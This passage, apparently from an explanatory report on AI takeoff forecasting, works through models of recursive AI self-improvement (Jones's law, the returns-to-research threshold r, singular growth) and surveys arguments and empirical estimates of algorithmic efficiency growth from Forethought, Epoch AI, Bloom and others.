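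The two numbers are easy to confuse because notation varies between papers. Ord uses r for the growth exponent, so the first row of the table has an r of 1.5 in his notation and 2 in that of most other papers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses φ for 1 − β, so the threshold can be written as either p = φ + λ > 1 or r = λ/(1 − φ) > 1.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, average estimates from three fields of AI research to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. This makes r and p both about 1.39, but only because β is so close to 1. In their example, each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

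A λ of 1.40 is hard to reconcile with λ representing duplicated effort. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Jones's law normally limits λ to 1. The acceleration in this example depends entirely on λ exceeding that limit. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and progress would very slowly decelerate.

### When AI supplies only part of the labour

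Before full automation, a gain in AI efficiency increases only part of the research labour. Suppose people and AI systems can replace each other freely and the number of people is fixed. If AI supplies 1% of the labour, doubling its efficiency adds 1% to the total. The growth exponent at any moment is 1 − β plus λ times AI's share of the labour, so it exceeds 1 when that share exceeds 1/r.

Progress starts to accelerate once AI does more than half of the research if r is 2, or more than five-sixths if r is 1.2. If r is below 1, no share is large enough. The growth exponent can therefore rise during the transition even if λ and β never change, and a value measured while people still do most of the research will be too low for the period that follows.

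The formula L = C × A also assumes that a better AI is worth the same as a larger number of old ones. This is reasonable if better methods only make the same system cheaper to run, but Chan and colleagues call it potentially questionable if the methods produce more intelligent systems. Tadepalli objects that the assumption implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

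The objection can support either a slower or a faster transition. If some research tasks are beyond weaker systems however many copies run, efficiency gains alone will not keep progress accelerating. But a more intelligent system may also be worth more than its gain in efficiency suggests. With λ = 1 and β = 1.5, r is 0.67 and ten doublings take 75 years. If doubling A were equivalent to quadrupling the number of researchers instead of doubling it, the growth exponent would rise from 0.5 to 1.5 and ten doublings would take 40 months, even though ideas would be getting harder to find at the same rate.

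### Growth that reaches infinity

When p is above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. At p = 1.5, with a first doubling of 12 months, the first ten take 40 months and all the rest together take little more than one. The rule therefore reaches infinity at 41 months, which is why this kind of growth is called singular. For any p above 1, the time until then is:

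1 / ((p − 1) × g)

where g is the growth rate at the start.

The formula's results depend on what "doubling time" means. Li and colleagues use the exponent of 1.39 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. If 4.5 months is the doubling time implied by the starting growth rate, the first doubling takes only 3.9 months because growth speeds up, and the model reaches infinity after 16.7 months. If 4.5 months is how long the first doubling takes, the model reaches infinity after 19 months.

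As p falls toward 1, the date of the explosion moves later without limit. With the same starting growth rate, it is about five years away at p = 1.1 and 54 years away at p = 1.01. Li and colleagues also studied a version in which improvements arrive at random, and found that the threshold stayed at r = 1 but the single date became a range of possible dates. If forecasters can't rule out values of p just above 1, the average waiting time can be infinite, even if they assume an explosion will eventually happen. In that case, the median date is more informative than the average.

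Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. Chan and colleagues note that some problems have to be solved in sequence, that hardware can run only so fast, and that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. The rule could still describe a 1,000-fold increase well before it fails, just as exponential growth describes a young population well until it runs short of food or space.

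Singular growth isn't necessary for a fast takeoff either. Ord imagines a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, the growth rate rises forever and the measure increases 1,000-fold in about a year, but it would still be finite at every future date. Growth with p = 1.01 and a first doubling of 12 months is singular, but takes more than nine and a half years to produce a 1,000-fold increase.

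Ord's example also departs from the power law, under which any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity. Other rules can closely match a power law over the observed range and then diverge from it. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity unless researchers already know the form of the rule. Such measurements are better evidence about the next few doublings, and a takeoff's length depends on those doublings if its upper mark is not too far away.

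### A toy model without an explosion

A simple model shows why some people doubt that self-improvement would be explosive at all. An AI does research at a rate equal to its intelligence, and its intelligence is its total research so far raised to a power a:

rate of research = intelligence = (total research)^a

If a is 1, intelligence grows exponentially. For any lower value, it grows only as a power of time:

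- With a = 2/3, intelligence grows as the square of time.
- With a = 1/2, it grows in a straight line.
- With a = 1/3, it grows as the square root of time, so each year's gain is smaller than the last.

If intelligence is instead the logarithm of total research, it is still below 17 after a million steps. A sceptic can conclude that an explosion requires research to have no diminishing returns at all, unlike most other difficult work.

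The calculation is correct. It is a special case of Jones's law in which there is no duplication, AI does all the work, and the power a equals r. The growth exponent is p = 2 − 1/a. The narrowing gaps of the hard intelligence hypothesis therefore appear only if a is below one half, that is, if doubling total research raises intelligence by less than 41%.

The conclusion is weaker than the calculation, because a = 1 isn't a natural upper limit. It applies when each discovery adds the same amount to efficiency, but many improvements are proportional. For example, a method might cut the cost of running a model by 10% however cheap the model already is. If every discovery worked that way and none became harder to find, efficiency would grow faster than any power of total research. In practice discoveries do become harder to find, and whether r is above or below 1 depends on how much harder. Past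 progress in AI offers some evidence on this.

The toy model also leaves out hardware. Suppose AI systems spend part of their time on research and part on making more chips. Both activities grow with the total amount of work the systems do, so total research eventually rises in proportion to the stock of chips C. Efficiency then rises as C^a, and the work done by all the chips together rises as C × C^a. Since the production of chips is proportional to that work, it follows the rule:

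dC/dt = s × C^(1+a)

where s is a constant. The exponent is above 1 for any positive a, so growth accelerates however sharply the returns to research diminish. Multiplying the machines would be enough for exponential growth even with no research, and research makes each machine more productive as well.

Suppose a is one half. A 32-fold increase in efficiency then takes 31 years if the stock of chips is fixed and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. If AI can also multiply its chips, and the first doubling of the chip stock takes 12 months, the same increase in efficiency takes 40 months, during which the stock grows 1,000-fold.

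This reply shows that progress could still accelerate, but not that a takeoff could last only weeks. Chan and colleagues point out that hardware improvements usually depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years, whereas developers can use better software almost immediately. If the first doubling of chips took four years instead of one, the same 1,000-fold growth would take 13 years. The model also assumes that AI systems can get all the energy and materials they need and that no stage of production has to wait for people. The reply doesn't apply when the stock of chips is fixed, as in a software intelligence explosion. In that case, progress accelerates only if r is above 1.

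## Judging whether improvement gets much harder above human level

Researchers can estimate from past progress how quickly AI has been getting harder to improve. This estimate helps predict takeoff only if the difficulty keeps rising at a similar rate above human level. If it rises much faster there, progress could slow just as AI takes over the research, even if returns had been good until then. Jones's law leaves out this possibility because it treats β, the exponent for how quickly ideas get harder to find, as a constant.

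There is no direct evidence about systems far above human level, so the arguments draw on evolution, other technologies and the mathematics of hard problems. Some of these arguments concern the first few steps above human level, while others concern only limits much further away.

### Limits far above human level

Intelligence can't grow forever in a finite universe. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, adds that many quantities grow rapidly for some time and then slow down. His example is world population, which grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century. A well-known model from 1960 predicted that it would reach infinity in 2026, but growth slowed, and the 2026 population is a little over eight billion.

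The same model's forecast of an infinite population was absurd, but it did much better over a shorter range. There were about three billion people in 1960, and the curve implied that the number would double by about 1993. It doubled in 1999, about six years later than predicted.

Much of Thorstad's case concerns growth far beyond human level. He disputes the claim that AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, arguing that even a slight fall in research productivity becomes large over many cycles of improvement. If each doubling takes 5% longer than the one before, the tenth takes about one and a half times as long as the first, and the hundredth takes 125 times as long. He accepts that falling productivity may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". He also sets a high standard for an intelligence explosion.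 He considers a doubling every two years too slow, since a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. But at that pace AI would become ten times as intelligent in under seven years, which many people would call a fast takeoff.

A hard limit on intelligence could in principle lie just above human level. Chalmers thinks this unlikely, because it would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had recently come close to the highest intelligence possible. This is a good argument against a hard limit, but a weaker one against improvement getting harder above human level.

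### What human evolution shows

Yudkowsky (2013) makes the fullest case for mild diminishing returns in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, starting with brain size. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, so our ancestors didn't need a hundred times as much brain to reach human intelligence. This counts against the idea that steady gains in intelligence always require exponential growth in hardware. Yudkowsky thinks most of the gain came from better algorithms, meaning changes in how the brain works.

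He then considers the human brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's supply. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favour a smaller brain and save the energy. Brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile.

The fossil record also shows no sign that each improvement took ten times as long as the last. Brain size rose at a steady or slightly increasing rate. Much more intense selection for intelligence could have hidden growing difficulty, but Yudkowsky argues against this using a result from genetics. If a mutation gives its carriers a reproductive advantage s in a population of N, it has a probability of about 2s of spreading to everyone, which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has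 a 6% chance of spreading to everyone and takes 875 generations, while one with a 0.3% advantage has a 0.6% chance and takes 8,750. If the benefits of each mutation had shrunk sharply, human evolution would have nearly stopped.

This argument is about reproductive success, which isn't the same as intelligence. Yudkowsky concedes that if our ancestors preferred mates who seemed even slightly cleverer, small gains in intelligence could have greatly increased reproductive success. Brain size is also a poor measure of the ability to do research, and none of this evidence covers intelligence above human level.

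A sceptic can use human dominance to argue that intelligence gets much harder to improve above our level. If intelligence made our species dominant, natural selection should have kept increasing it until further gains were no longer worthwhile. Yudkowsky agrees that there has been no strong pressure for bigger brains very recently, since Neanderthals may have had larger ones than we do. But this halt is better evidence that bigger brains have biological drawbacks than that intelligence is hard to improve. Bigger brains make childbirth more dangerous and need more food, and AI developers face neither problem.

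Suppose that constant effort by evolution produced roughly constant gains in intelligence. Yudkowsky then lets the improving mind supply the effort itself, which gives the toy model from the previous section with a = 1, where intelligence grows exponentially. Evolution is therefore some evidence that intelligence would double at a steady rate. For each doubling to take less time than the last, returns would have to be better than this, or growing hardware would have to help.

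### Gains that happen only once

Better brains may explain only part of the difference between people and chimpanzees. People are also far more numerous and pass on what they learn. If human success came mainly from acquiring language, an AI with a better mind than ours might have no comparable leap left to make. Abstract thought could be a similar threshold, if any mind capable of it can understand everything there is to understand.

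Yudkowsky doubts that people are far past either threshold. People share knowledge through speech and years of schooling, whereas AI systems could copy a skill exactly. He cites a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but it could not give one member's skill to all the others. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which weakens the example. On abstract thought, he argues that a mind able to grasp more concepts must have something to gain, since many people try to learn linear algebra and fail.

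This reply makes further leaps plausible but doesn't show that any are close. Forecasters still have no good reason to assume that the next step up from humans will matter as much as the step from chimpanzees to humans.

### Thinking faster

An AI no more intelligent than its makers could still think faster. This matters because some discoveries depend on earlier ones, so adding researchers can't always make up for a lack of time. Computers can carry out far more steps in sequence than people can. If people had talked nonstop for the past 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, they would have made about a trillion. Yudkowsky estimates that a 2013 processor could perform a hundred times that many sequential operations in a day.

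Faster thinking helps most in fields like mathematics, where thinking is nearly all of the work. Astronomers who thought twice as fast would mostly spend longer waiting for telescopes. Yudkowsky suggests checking whether a laboratory closes at night. If it does, the researchers' time must limit its progress more than the equipment does. By this test, faster thinking would help AI research less, because developers run their chips day and night. Yudkowsky expects better algorithms to matter more than speed.

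He also shows how much delays can slow growth even when returns are good. In the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and output doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late. With the same returns and no late neutrons, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

### Better designers and better designs

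Chalmers's proportionality thesis is that a designer 10% more intelligent than another can build a system at least 10% more intelligent than the best system the other can build. If this is true and people can build an AI 10% more intelligent than themselves, that AI can build one at least 21% more intelligent than people, and a hundredfold gain takes at most 49 generations.

The forum post *Why AI may not foom* turns the thesis into an equation for exponential growth, which requires adding an assumption about time that the thesis does not specify. Forty-nine generations take about four years at one a month and half a century at one a year, so takeoff could be slow even if the thesis is true.

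Chalmers thinks a 10% gain in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs that made the next gain much larger than 10%. He gives the example of Alan Turing, who could design a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Chalmers considers the difference in their design ability relatively small.

Thorstad has several objections to this example. It comes from the beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained, so it doesn't show what happens after many rounds of improvement. Turing's design ability may have been far above average rather than slightly above it. Some of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent but much worse at designing computers. His machines also had no obvious ability to design anything themselves.

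These objections succeed, and they leave little direct evidence for the thesis. But they don't show that the thesis is false just above human level, which is the only range where its defenders need it to be true.

### When difficulty rises with the square of intelligence

Ramez Naam's 2014 essay *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, which he later updated, argues that returns to intelligence diminish steeply because most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. In chemistry, even the fastest approximate methods of simulating molecules need four times as much computation for a system twice the size. If designing intelligence is like this, and a team builds an AI twice as intelligent as the team, that AI can design a successor 41% more intelligent than itself, which can design one 19% more intelligent again. No later AI is ever more than twice as intelligent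 as the first.

Naam's figures are correct if each generation has the same amount of time and starts its design from scratch. But real developers keep their predecessors' methods. The table below compares Naam's rule with one in which the difficulty is the same but research accumulates, with the team's intelligence set to 1.

| AI generation | Each design starts from nothing | Research accumulates |
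|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 8.6 |

The ceiling disappears when research accumulates, and the gap approaches two units per generation. This corresponds to β = 2 and a growth exponent of 0, so progress is still slow, with every doubling taking twice as long as the last. Naam's conclusion that takeoff would be slow therefore still holds after the correction, provided that difficulty rises with the square of intelligence and the AI has no additional hardware.

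Naam has little evidence for the square, which he bases on an analogy between making a mind more intelligent and simulating a larger molecule. Nothing in chemistry implies that the two get harder at the same rate. The essayist Gwern adds in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that many proofs of difficulty apply only to exact solutions in the worst case. For example, finding the shortest route through many cities is a standard hard problem, yet researchers have found a route through 1.9 million cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible. Gwern also points out that an AI could obtain more computing power, which Naam's calculation leaves out.

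Naam's other example is Intel. Its engineers use the latest chips to design better ones, but this feedback never made chips improve at an accelerating rate. Thorstad cites an estimate that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. If chips doubled in capacity every two years, that fall was spread over 21 or 22 doublings, so each doubling took only about 14% more research than the last.

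If every doubling in capacity had also doubled the amount of research, each would have taken 43% less time than the one before. That didn't happen at Intel because people still did most of the thinking, so Intel's history is weak evidence against a takeoff in which AI does the research.

Other fields have fared much worse. Thorstad reports that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from more than 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He is right that ideas usually get harder to find, but the rate varies so much between fields that only measurements of AI research itself can show how quickly this has happened in AI.

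### Learning from people and from the world

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning software Keras, disputes the idea that intelligence is a property of the brain alone. In the summary of his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet says that our environment, not our brain, is the bottleneck, and that human intelligence lies largely in our civilisation. If so, a better brain would achieve little without a better environment. According to Mind Matters (2018), Chollet expects intelligence to keep advancing, but only linearly.

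Part of Chollet's argument relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, that no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky replied that the theorem covers every imaginable world, including those where the past is no guide to the future, and that simple methods can work very widely in our world. If a coin of unknown bias has come up heads 150 times and tails 75 times, a good rule is to go by the past flips and expect heads with a probability of about two-thirds. The same rule works for coins with any other bias, and loses almost no accuracy if the coin is fair.

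Chollet's point about civilisation is harder to answer. Yudkowsky's counterexample is Go, which people learn from stronger players and a long record of past games. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had no human games to learn from, but became far better than any person in three days by playing against itself. This worked because a computer can play millions of games and check who won without any contact with the outside world, but most research can't be done and checked this way.

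This difference may explain why improvement could get harder at about human level in particular. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that he knew of no reason for the difficulty to rise sharply there. One reason now is that language models learn much of what they know from text written by people. That text contains many examples of better work than a model below human level can do, but once a model is above human level, developers need other sources of training, such as experiments or problems with answers that a computer can check.

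Such problems are easy to generate in mathematics and programming but much harder to generate for work that takes months to succeed or fail, including deciding which research is worth doing. Progress above human level could therefore continue rapidly in some abilities and slow down in others. Of the arguments for steep diminishing returns, this one applies most directly to progress just above human level, but it doesn't show how large the slowdown would be.

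### Capability as the logarithm of computing power

A more recent argument is based on how AI models improve with scale. In February 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, according to *Intelligence = log(Compute)*, a post on the blog "just a tourist". If so, every tenfold increase in computing power and data adds the same amount of capability. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, makes a similar argument in a post, based on the steady rise in chess programs' Elo ratings over more than 30 years.

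The logarithm is only an approximation. Formal scaling laws predict a model's error on unseen text, which falls as a power of the model's size and the amount of data until it approaches a minimum. The approximation is still close enough to show what would follow if capability rose by one step with every tenfold increase in effective compute.

A laboratory that keeps the same chips and methods can improve its models only by training them for longer. A one-month training run would have to become a ten-month run for one step of improvement and a hundred-month run for two, so progress would practically stop.

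If effective compute instead grows tenfold every year, capability rises by one step a year. Steps take longer only if compute growth slows, as Nesov expects in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*. Developers took a year to make models ten times larger in 2025–2026, and he thinks the next two tenfold increases will take two years and then four, with perhaps a similar amount of progress each time. The slowdown he expects comes from hardware supply, and would happen even if models were still below human level.

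The outcome is less obvious when AI systems do the research that raises effective compute. Suppose the stock of chips is fixed and β is 1, so each tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency takes ten times as much research as the last. The table shows how long four steps take if the first takes a year.

| Increase in the rate of research after each step | Each step compared with the last | Four steps |
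|---|---|---|
| 5 times | Twice as long | 15 years |
| 10 times | The same | 4 years |
| 20 times | Half as long | 1.9 years |

Capability is the logarithm of effective compute in all three rows. The logarithm determines how much capability a step adds, but the length of takeoff depends on how much more research that added capability makes possible. If a tenfold gain in efficiency also means the AI needs a tenth of the compute to run, the same chips can run ten times as many copies. That would be enough for the middle row if the copies never duplicated one another's work. Any improvement in the quality of their ideas would move the result towards the bottom row.

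Slow takeoff needs the further assumption that extra intelligence and extra copies add little to research. Yudkowsky calls this case an "intelligence fizzle", in which millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish only logarithmically more than one. He doesn't find this plausible, partly because von Neumann achieved far more than twice as much as an average person, though his brain was less than twice the size.

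The table also assumes that efficiency can keep rising on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* examines whether it can. Some new methods may help only in larger training runs. If so, part of past algorithmic progress depended on growth in computing power, and a laboratory that stopped adding chips would find improvement harder than one would expect from its past progress.

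### Making intelligence and using it

Diminishing returns can mean that each gain in intelligence takes more resources to produce than the last, or that each gain achieves less. Forecasters can easily confuse the two, because both can appear as a flattening curve on a graph of results.

Suppose an AI makes a mistake in 10% of the steps of a task, its successor in 1%, and the next system in 0.1%. If a single mistake ruins the task, the number of steps a system can complete with a 90% chance of success rises from 1 to 10 and then to 105, so each improvement makes the achievable task about ten times as long. The same progress looks like a sharp slowdown when measured by the share of correct steps, which rises by nine percentage points and then by less than one.

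Other uses of intelligence soon stop benefiting from more of it. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an animal that can already outwit the deer it hunts gains nothing by outwitting them more thoroughly. The need for practical work can also delay the benefits of an intellectual breakthrough. In 2013 Yudkowsky thought that if an AI could predict the structure of proteins by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology was likely to follow very soon. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved that problem for single proteins in 2020, but six years later there is still no such technology. AlphaFold can't plan a research programme, so a general superintelligence might get much further, but Yudkowsky clearly underestimated the work that would remain after the prediction problem.

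Obstacles like this could limit what superhuman AI does for medicine or industry without slowing takeoff, because takeoff depends on one use of intelligence, improving AI. Chalmers distinguishes abilities that help create systems with more of the same ability, such as programming, from other abilities people care about, such as doing science or making peace. If these other abilities depend only weakly on programming ability, they could lag behind while it grows explosively. An AI could also transform medicine but be no better than people at finding new algorithms, in which case its successors would arrive no faster than before.

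## Estimating returns to research from past progress

A software intelligence explosion requires the returns to research, r, to be above 1, where r is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. AI research isn't yet fully automated, but r also applies to research by people, so researchers can estimate it from how fast efficiency and cumulative effort have grown so far.

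### Dividing one growth rate by another

The simplest method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. It follows from Jones's law. Writing R for research effort and dividing both sides of the law by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

g_A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

More research effort raises this growth rate, and harder problems lower it. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, the two effects must cancel, so R^λ must grow exactly as fast as A^β. Raising a quantity to a power multiplies its growth rate by that power. With g_R for the growth rate of research effort, this means:

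λ × g_R = β × g_A, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

A growth rate here is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so tripling every year is a rate of ln 3, or 1.10. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses threefold yearly growth for both efficiency and research effort, which makes r = 1.10/1.10 = 1. The efficiency figure comes from a study of language models, and the research effort figure reflects growth in staff at AI companies and in the number of AI chips. Under steady growth, cumulative effort rises at the same rate as yearly effort, so either can be used to calculate r.

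The result changes greatly when other published efficiency rates are used. Cunningham and colleagues also list estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, the second from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The sixfold rate cited by Genewein and colleagues lies between them. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, so the table gives r for both ends of that range. Its last column assumes that AI then does all the research without duplication, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months.

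| Yearly growth in efficiency | r if research effort doubles each year | r if research effort triples each year | Ten doublings, using r from the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.58 | 1.00 | 10 years |
| 3.5-fold | 1.81 | 1.14 | 7 years |
| 6-fold | 2.58 | 1.63 | 4 years |
| 10-fold | 3.32 | 2.10 | 3.2 years |

The threefold estimate covers only pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, while the 3.5-fold and tenfold estimates cover the whole process of developing a model. The wider definition therefore explains little of the gap between the threefold and tenfold estimates, most of which reflects how hard efficiency is to measure.

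### Why the ratio fails when progress accelerates

The ratio equals r only while efficiency grows at a steady rate. If that rate is changing, Jones's law gives:

g_A / g_R = r − h / (β × g_R)

where h is the growth rate of g_A itself. The ratio is therefore too low while progress is speeding up and too high while it is slowing down.

Suppose λ and β are both 1, so r is 1, and efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year. If developers then start increasing research effort tenfold a year, efficiency rises 5.3-fold in the first year. The ratio for that year is 0.72, although r is still 1.

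The method cannot estimate r once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Research effort is then proportional to efficiency, so the ratio is 1 whether r is 0.5 or 2. Comparing efficiency with cumulative effort would avoid this problem if there were no duplication, but researchers would need to know how much effort preceded their data.

Cunningham and colleagues think the smooth record of algorithmic progress makes steady growth a reasonable assumption for the past. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, recommend the ratio only for rough estimates. Where they have enough data, they fit a version of Jones's law in which progress is partly random. Another drawback of assuming steady growth is that it gives only the ratio of λ to β, while the length of a takeoff also depends on β itself.

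### Ideas getting harder to find

The best-known estimates of this kind come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors. For the American economy as a whole, they measured progress by total factor productivity, which is how much the economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. According to Erdil and colleagues, productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27, and Bloom's own method gave 0.32. At 0.32, doubling productivity takes nearly nine times as much research.

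An r this low would rule out a software intelligence explosion, but a figure for a whole economy is weak evidence about AI. Bloom's finding that ideas get harder to find means that β is above 0, so steady progress needs ever more research, but r could still be 1 or higher. Progress in computer hardware has needed ever more research, yet Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, estimated that the price of computing halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. His figure for the graphics chips used in AI was about five. Both estimates are probably too high, because some of the savings came from production experience and larger factories rather than research.

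Erdil and colleagues reanalysed Bloom's data on the American economy and got a similar r of about 0.25, but they could not show that research effort had affected productivity. When they repeated the analysis on 100 resampled versions of the data, λ was negative in six, which would mean that more research slows progress. Research effort and productivity had risen together so closely that 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for separating λ from β. The estimate therefore relies on the assumption that research effort, measured this way, drives productivity, which is reasonable but gets little support from the data.

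### Estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues also studied the progress of Stockfish, a leading chess program, from 2013 to 2024. They converted its gains in playing strength into gains in efficiency, counting about 99 Elo points as one doubling because doubling the computing power adds roughly that much. Tadepalli gives their result as an r of 0.83, with a range of 0.53 to 1.12. Progress was uneven, with a large jump in 2020 when the program adopted neural networks.

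Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), put more weight on image recognition, which is closer to modern AI. Erdil and colleagues measured effort in that field by the number of researchers who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. Their central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. They also estimated r at 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of optimisation, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. For reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, the estimate was 1.6, but it measured savings in data rather than computing power.

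A later Epoch AI analysis, which Tadepalli lists, estimated r at 1.89 for language models, the most relevant field. The range was 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold of 1. For image recognition, the estimate was 1.26, with a range that extends below 1.

Forethought also compared how long efficiency has taken to double in different fields:

- 9 to 16 months for image recognition, depending on the study
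- 4 to 6 months for translation
- 4 months for Go, and 25 days for the video game Dota, over short periods
- 8 months for training language models, with a range of 5 to 14
- 3.6 months for the cost of running language models, although this includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins

Forethought estimated that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, a figure between the slower estimate for training and the faster one for running them. At that rate, efficiency grows fourfold a year, so r would be 1.26 if research effort tripled annually.

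Forethought's estimate for algorithms in general uses a median improvement of 28% a year on problems with large datasets. The numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year over several decades. Together, these rates put r at around 4. Forethought is very cautious about this figure because few of those programmers were looking for better algorithms.

### From cheaper models to more capable ones

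These figures mostly measure how much less compute it now takes to train a model to a fixed level of performance. But a software intelligence explosion depends on how much more research AI systems can do on the same chips. Forethought therefore adjusts its estimates in several ways.

One adjustment is for improvements made after pretraining, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and software that lets a model use tools. Anthropic informally estimated that these were worth a threefold increase in computing power each year, compared with 2.8-fold for better pretraining algorithms. The two effects multiply, so together they would be worth an 8.4-fold increase each year, which roughly doubles the growth rate and therefore r.

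Forethought adds up to another factor of two for new capabilities. It counts a capability gain as one doubling if the gain increases AI's cognitive output as much as running twice as many copies would. Developers seem to value capability more than savings. They were more excited by GPT-4, which could do more than GPT-3.5, than by GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did similar work at lower cost. With these adjustments, Forethought's best guess for r is between 1 and 4.

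The second factor of two is a judgment rather than a measurement, and it could count some progress twice. A developer can use a more efficient training method to make a model cheaper or more capable, but can't put the whole gain into both. Forethought accepts that the two rates of improvement can't simply be added.

The estimate of r could also be lower if it is based on the efficiency of running models rather than training them. If a new method allows a model to be half the size, running it takes half as much compute, and training it takes about a quarter as much because a smaller model also needs less data. If all progress took this form, training efficiency would double twice for every doubling of running efficiency, and the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition would become 0.7. In practice, the two seem to have improved at similar rates. OpenAI found that image-recognition systems took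 16 months to become twice as efficient to train and 15 months to become twice as efficient to run.

Finally, Forethought lowers its range to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips. More chips let them run more and larger experiments, so some of the progress that the calculation attributes to researchers may have come from hardware. Because the corrected range includes values below and above 1, Forethought's evidence makes a software intelligence explosion plausible but doesn't show that it would happen.

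### Estimates from 2026

In October 2026, Tadepalli combined four measures of efficiency. He gave half the weight to the cost of running models, which determines how many AI researchers a given number of chips can support. He measured growth in research effort by staff growth at leading AI companies, which was about 2.4-fold a year. The last column of the table divides each rate by that growth.

| What fell in cost | Period | Yearly growth in efficiency | Weight | r |
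|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a model with a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Training a language model to a fixed standard | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Training an image-recognition system to a fixed standard | 2012–2022 | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training a language model, counting only gains that work at any scale | 2012–2023 | 1.1-fold | 1/6 | 0.10 |
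| Weighted average | | 2.5-fold | | 1.07 |

Tadepalli's 95% interval for r runs from 0.45 to 2.52, and r was above 1 in 56% of his simulations. The growth rate of efficiency is his largest source of uncertainty. Without the lowest of the four measures, r would have been 1.26.

Some evidence goes against that lowest measure. Cunningham and colleagues report that, between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the training needed to match GPT-2 about 700-fold, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so at small scale methods have improved much faster than 1.1-fold a year. But a method that helps small models may not help large ones as much.

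Epoch AI's tenfold estimate, also from 2026, is much further from the average. Combined with Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, it would make r about 2.7. AI companies have published little about the computing power behind their models since 2024, so recent rates are hard to check.

Prices are a poor guide to algorithmic progress, although they are easier to observe. The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. Much of that decline comes from cheaper hardware, changes in pricing, and developers spending more on training to make models cheaper to run. Tadepalli based his main estimate on a figure that excludes hardware improvements, but that figure comes from a small set of models with publicly available weights.

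His figures also cover different periods. The three training measures begin in 2012 and end in 2022 or 2023, the figure for running costs covers April 2024 to November 2025, and most of the staff growth has happened since late 2022. If efficiency improved at a different pace before the hiring boom, the ratio compares the results of one period with the effort of another.

### What counts as research effort

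Measuring research effort is just as difficult. Headcounts include people who do no research, and they give a new graduate the same weight as a leading scientist. It is also unclear whose work to count. Research and engineering staff across the AI sector grew by only about 23% a year. Tadepalli's r would be 4.4 if it were calculated with that figure instead of staff growth at the leading companies. Erdil and colleagues explain that narrow measures grow faster when a field is new because they start from a lower base.

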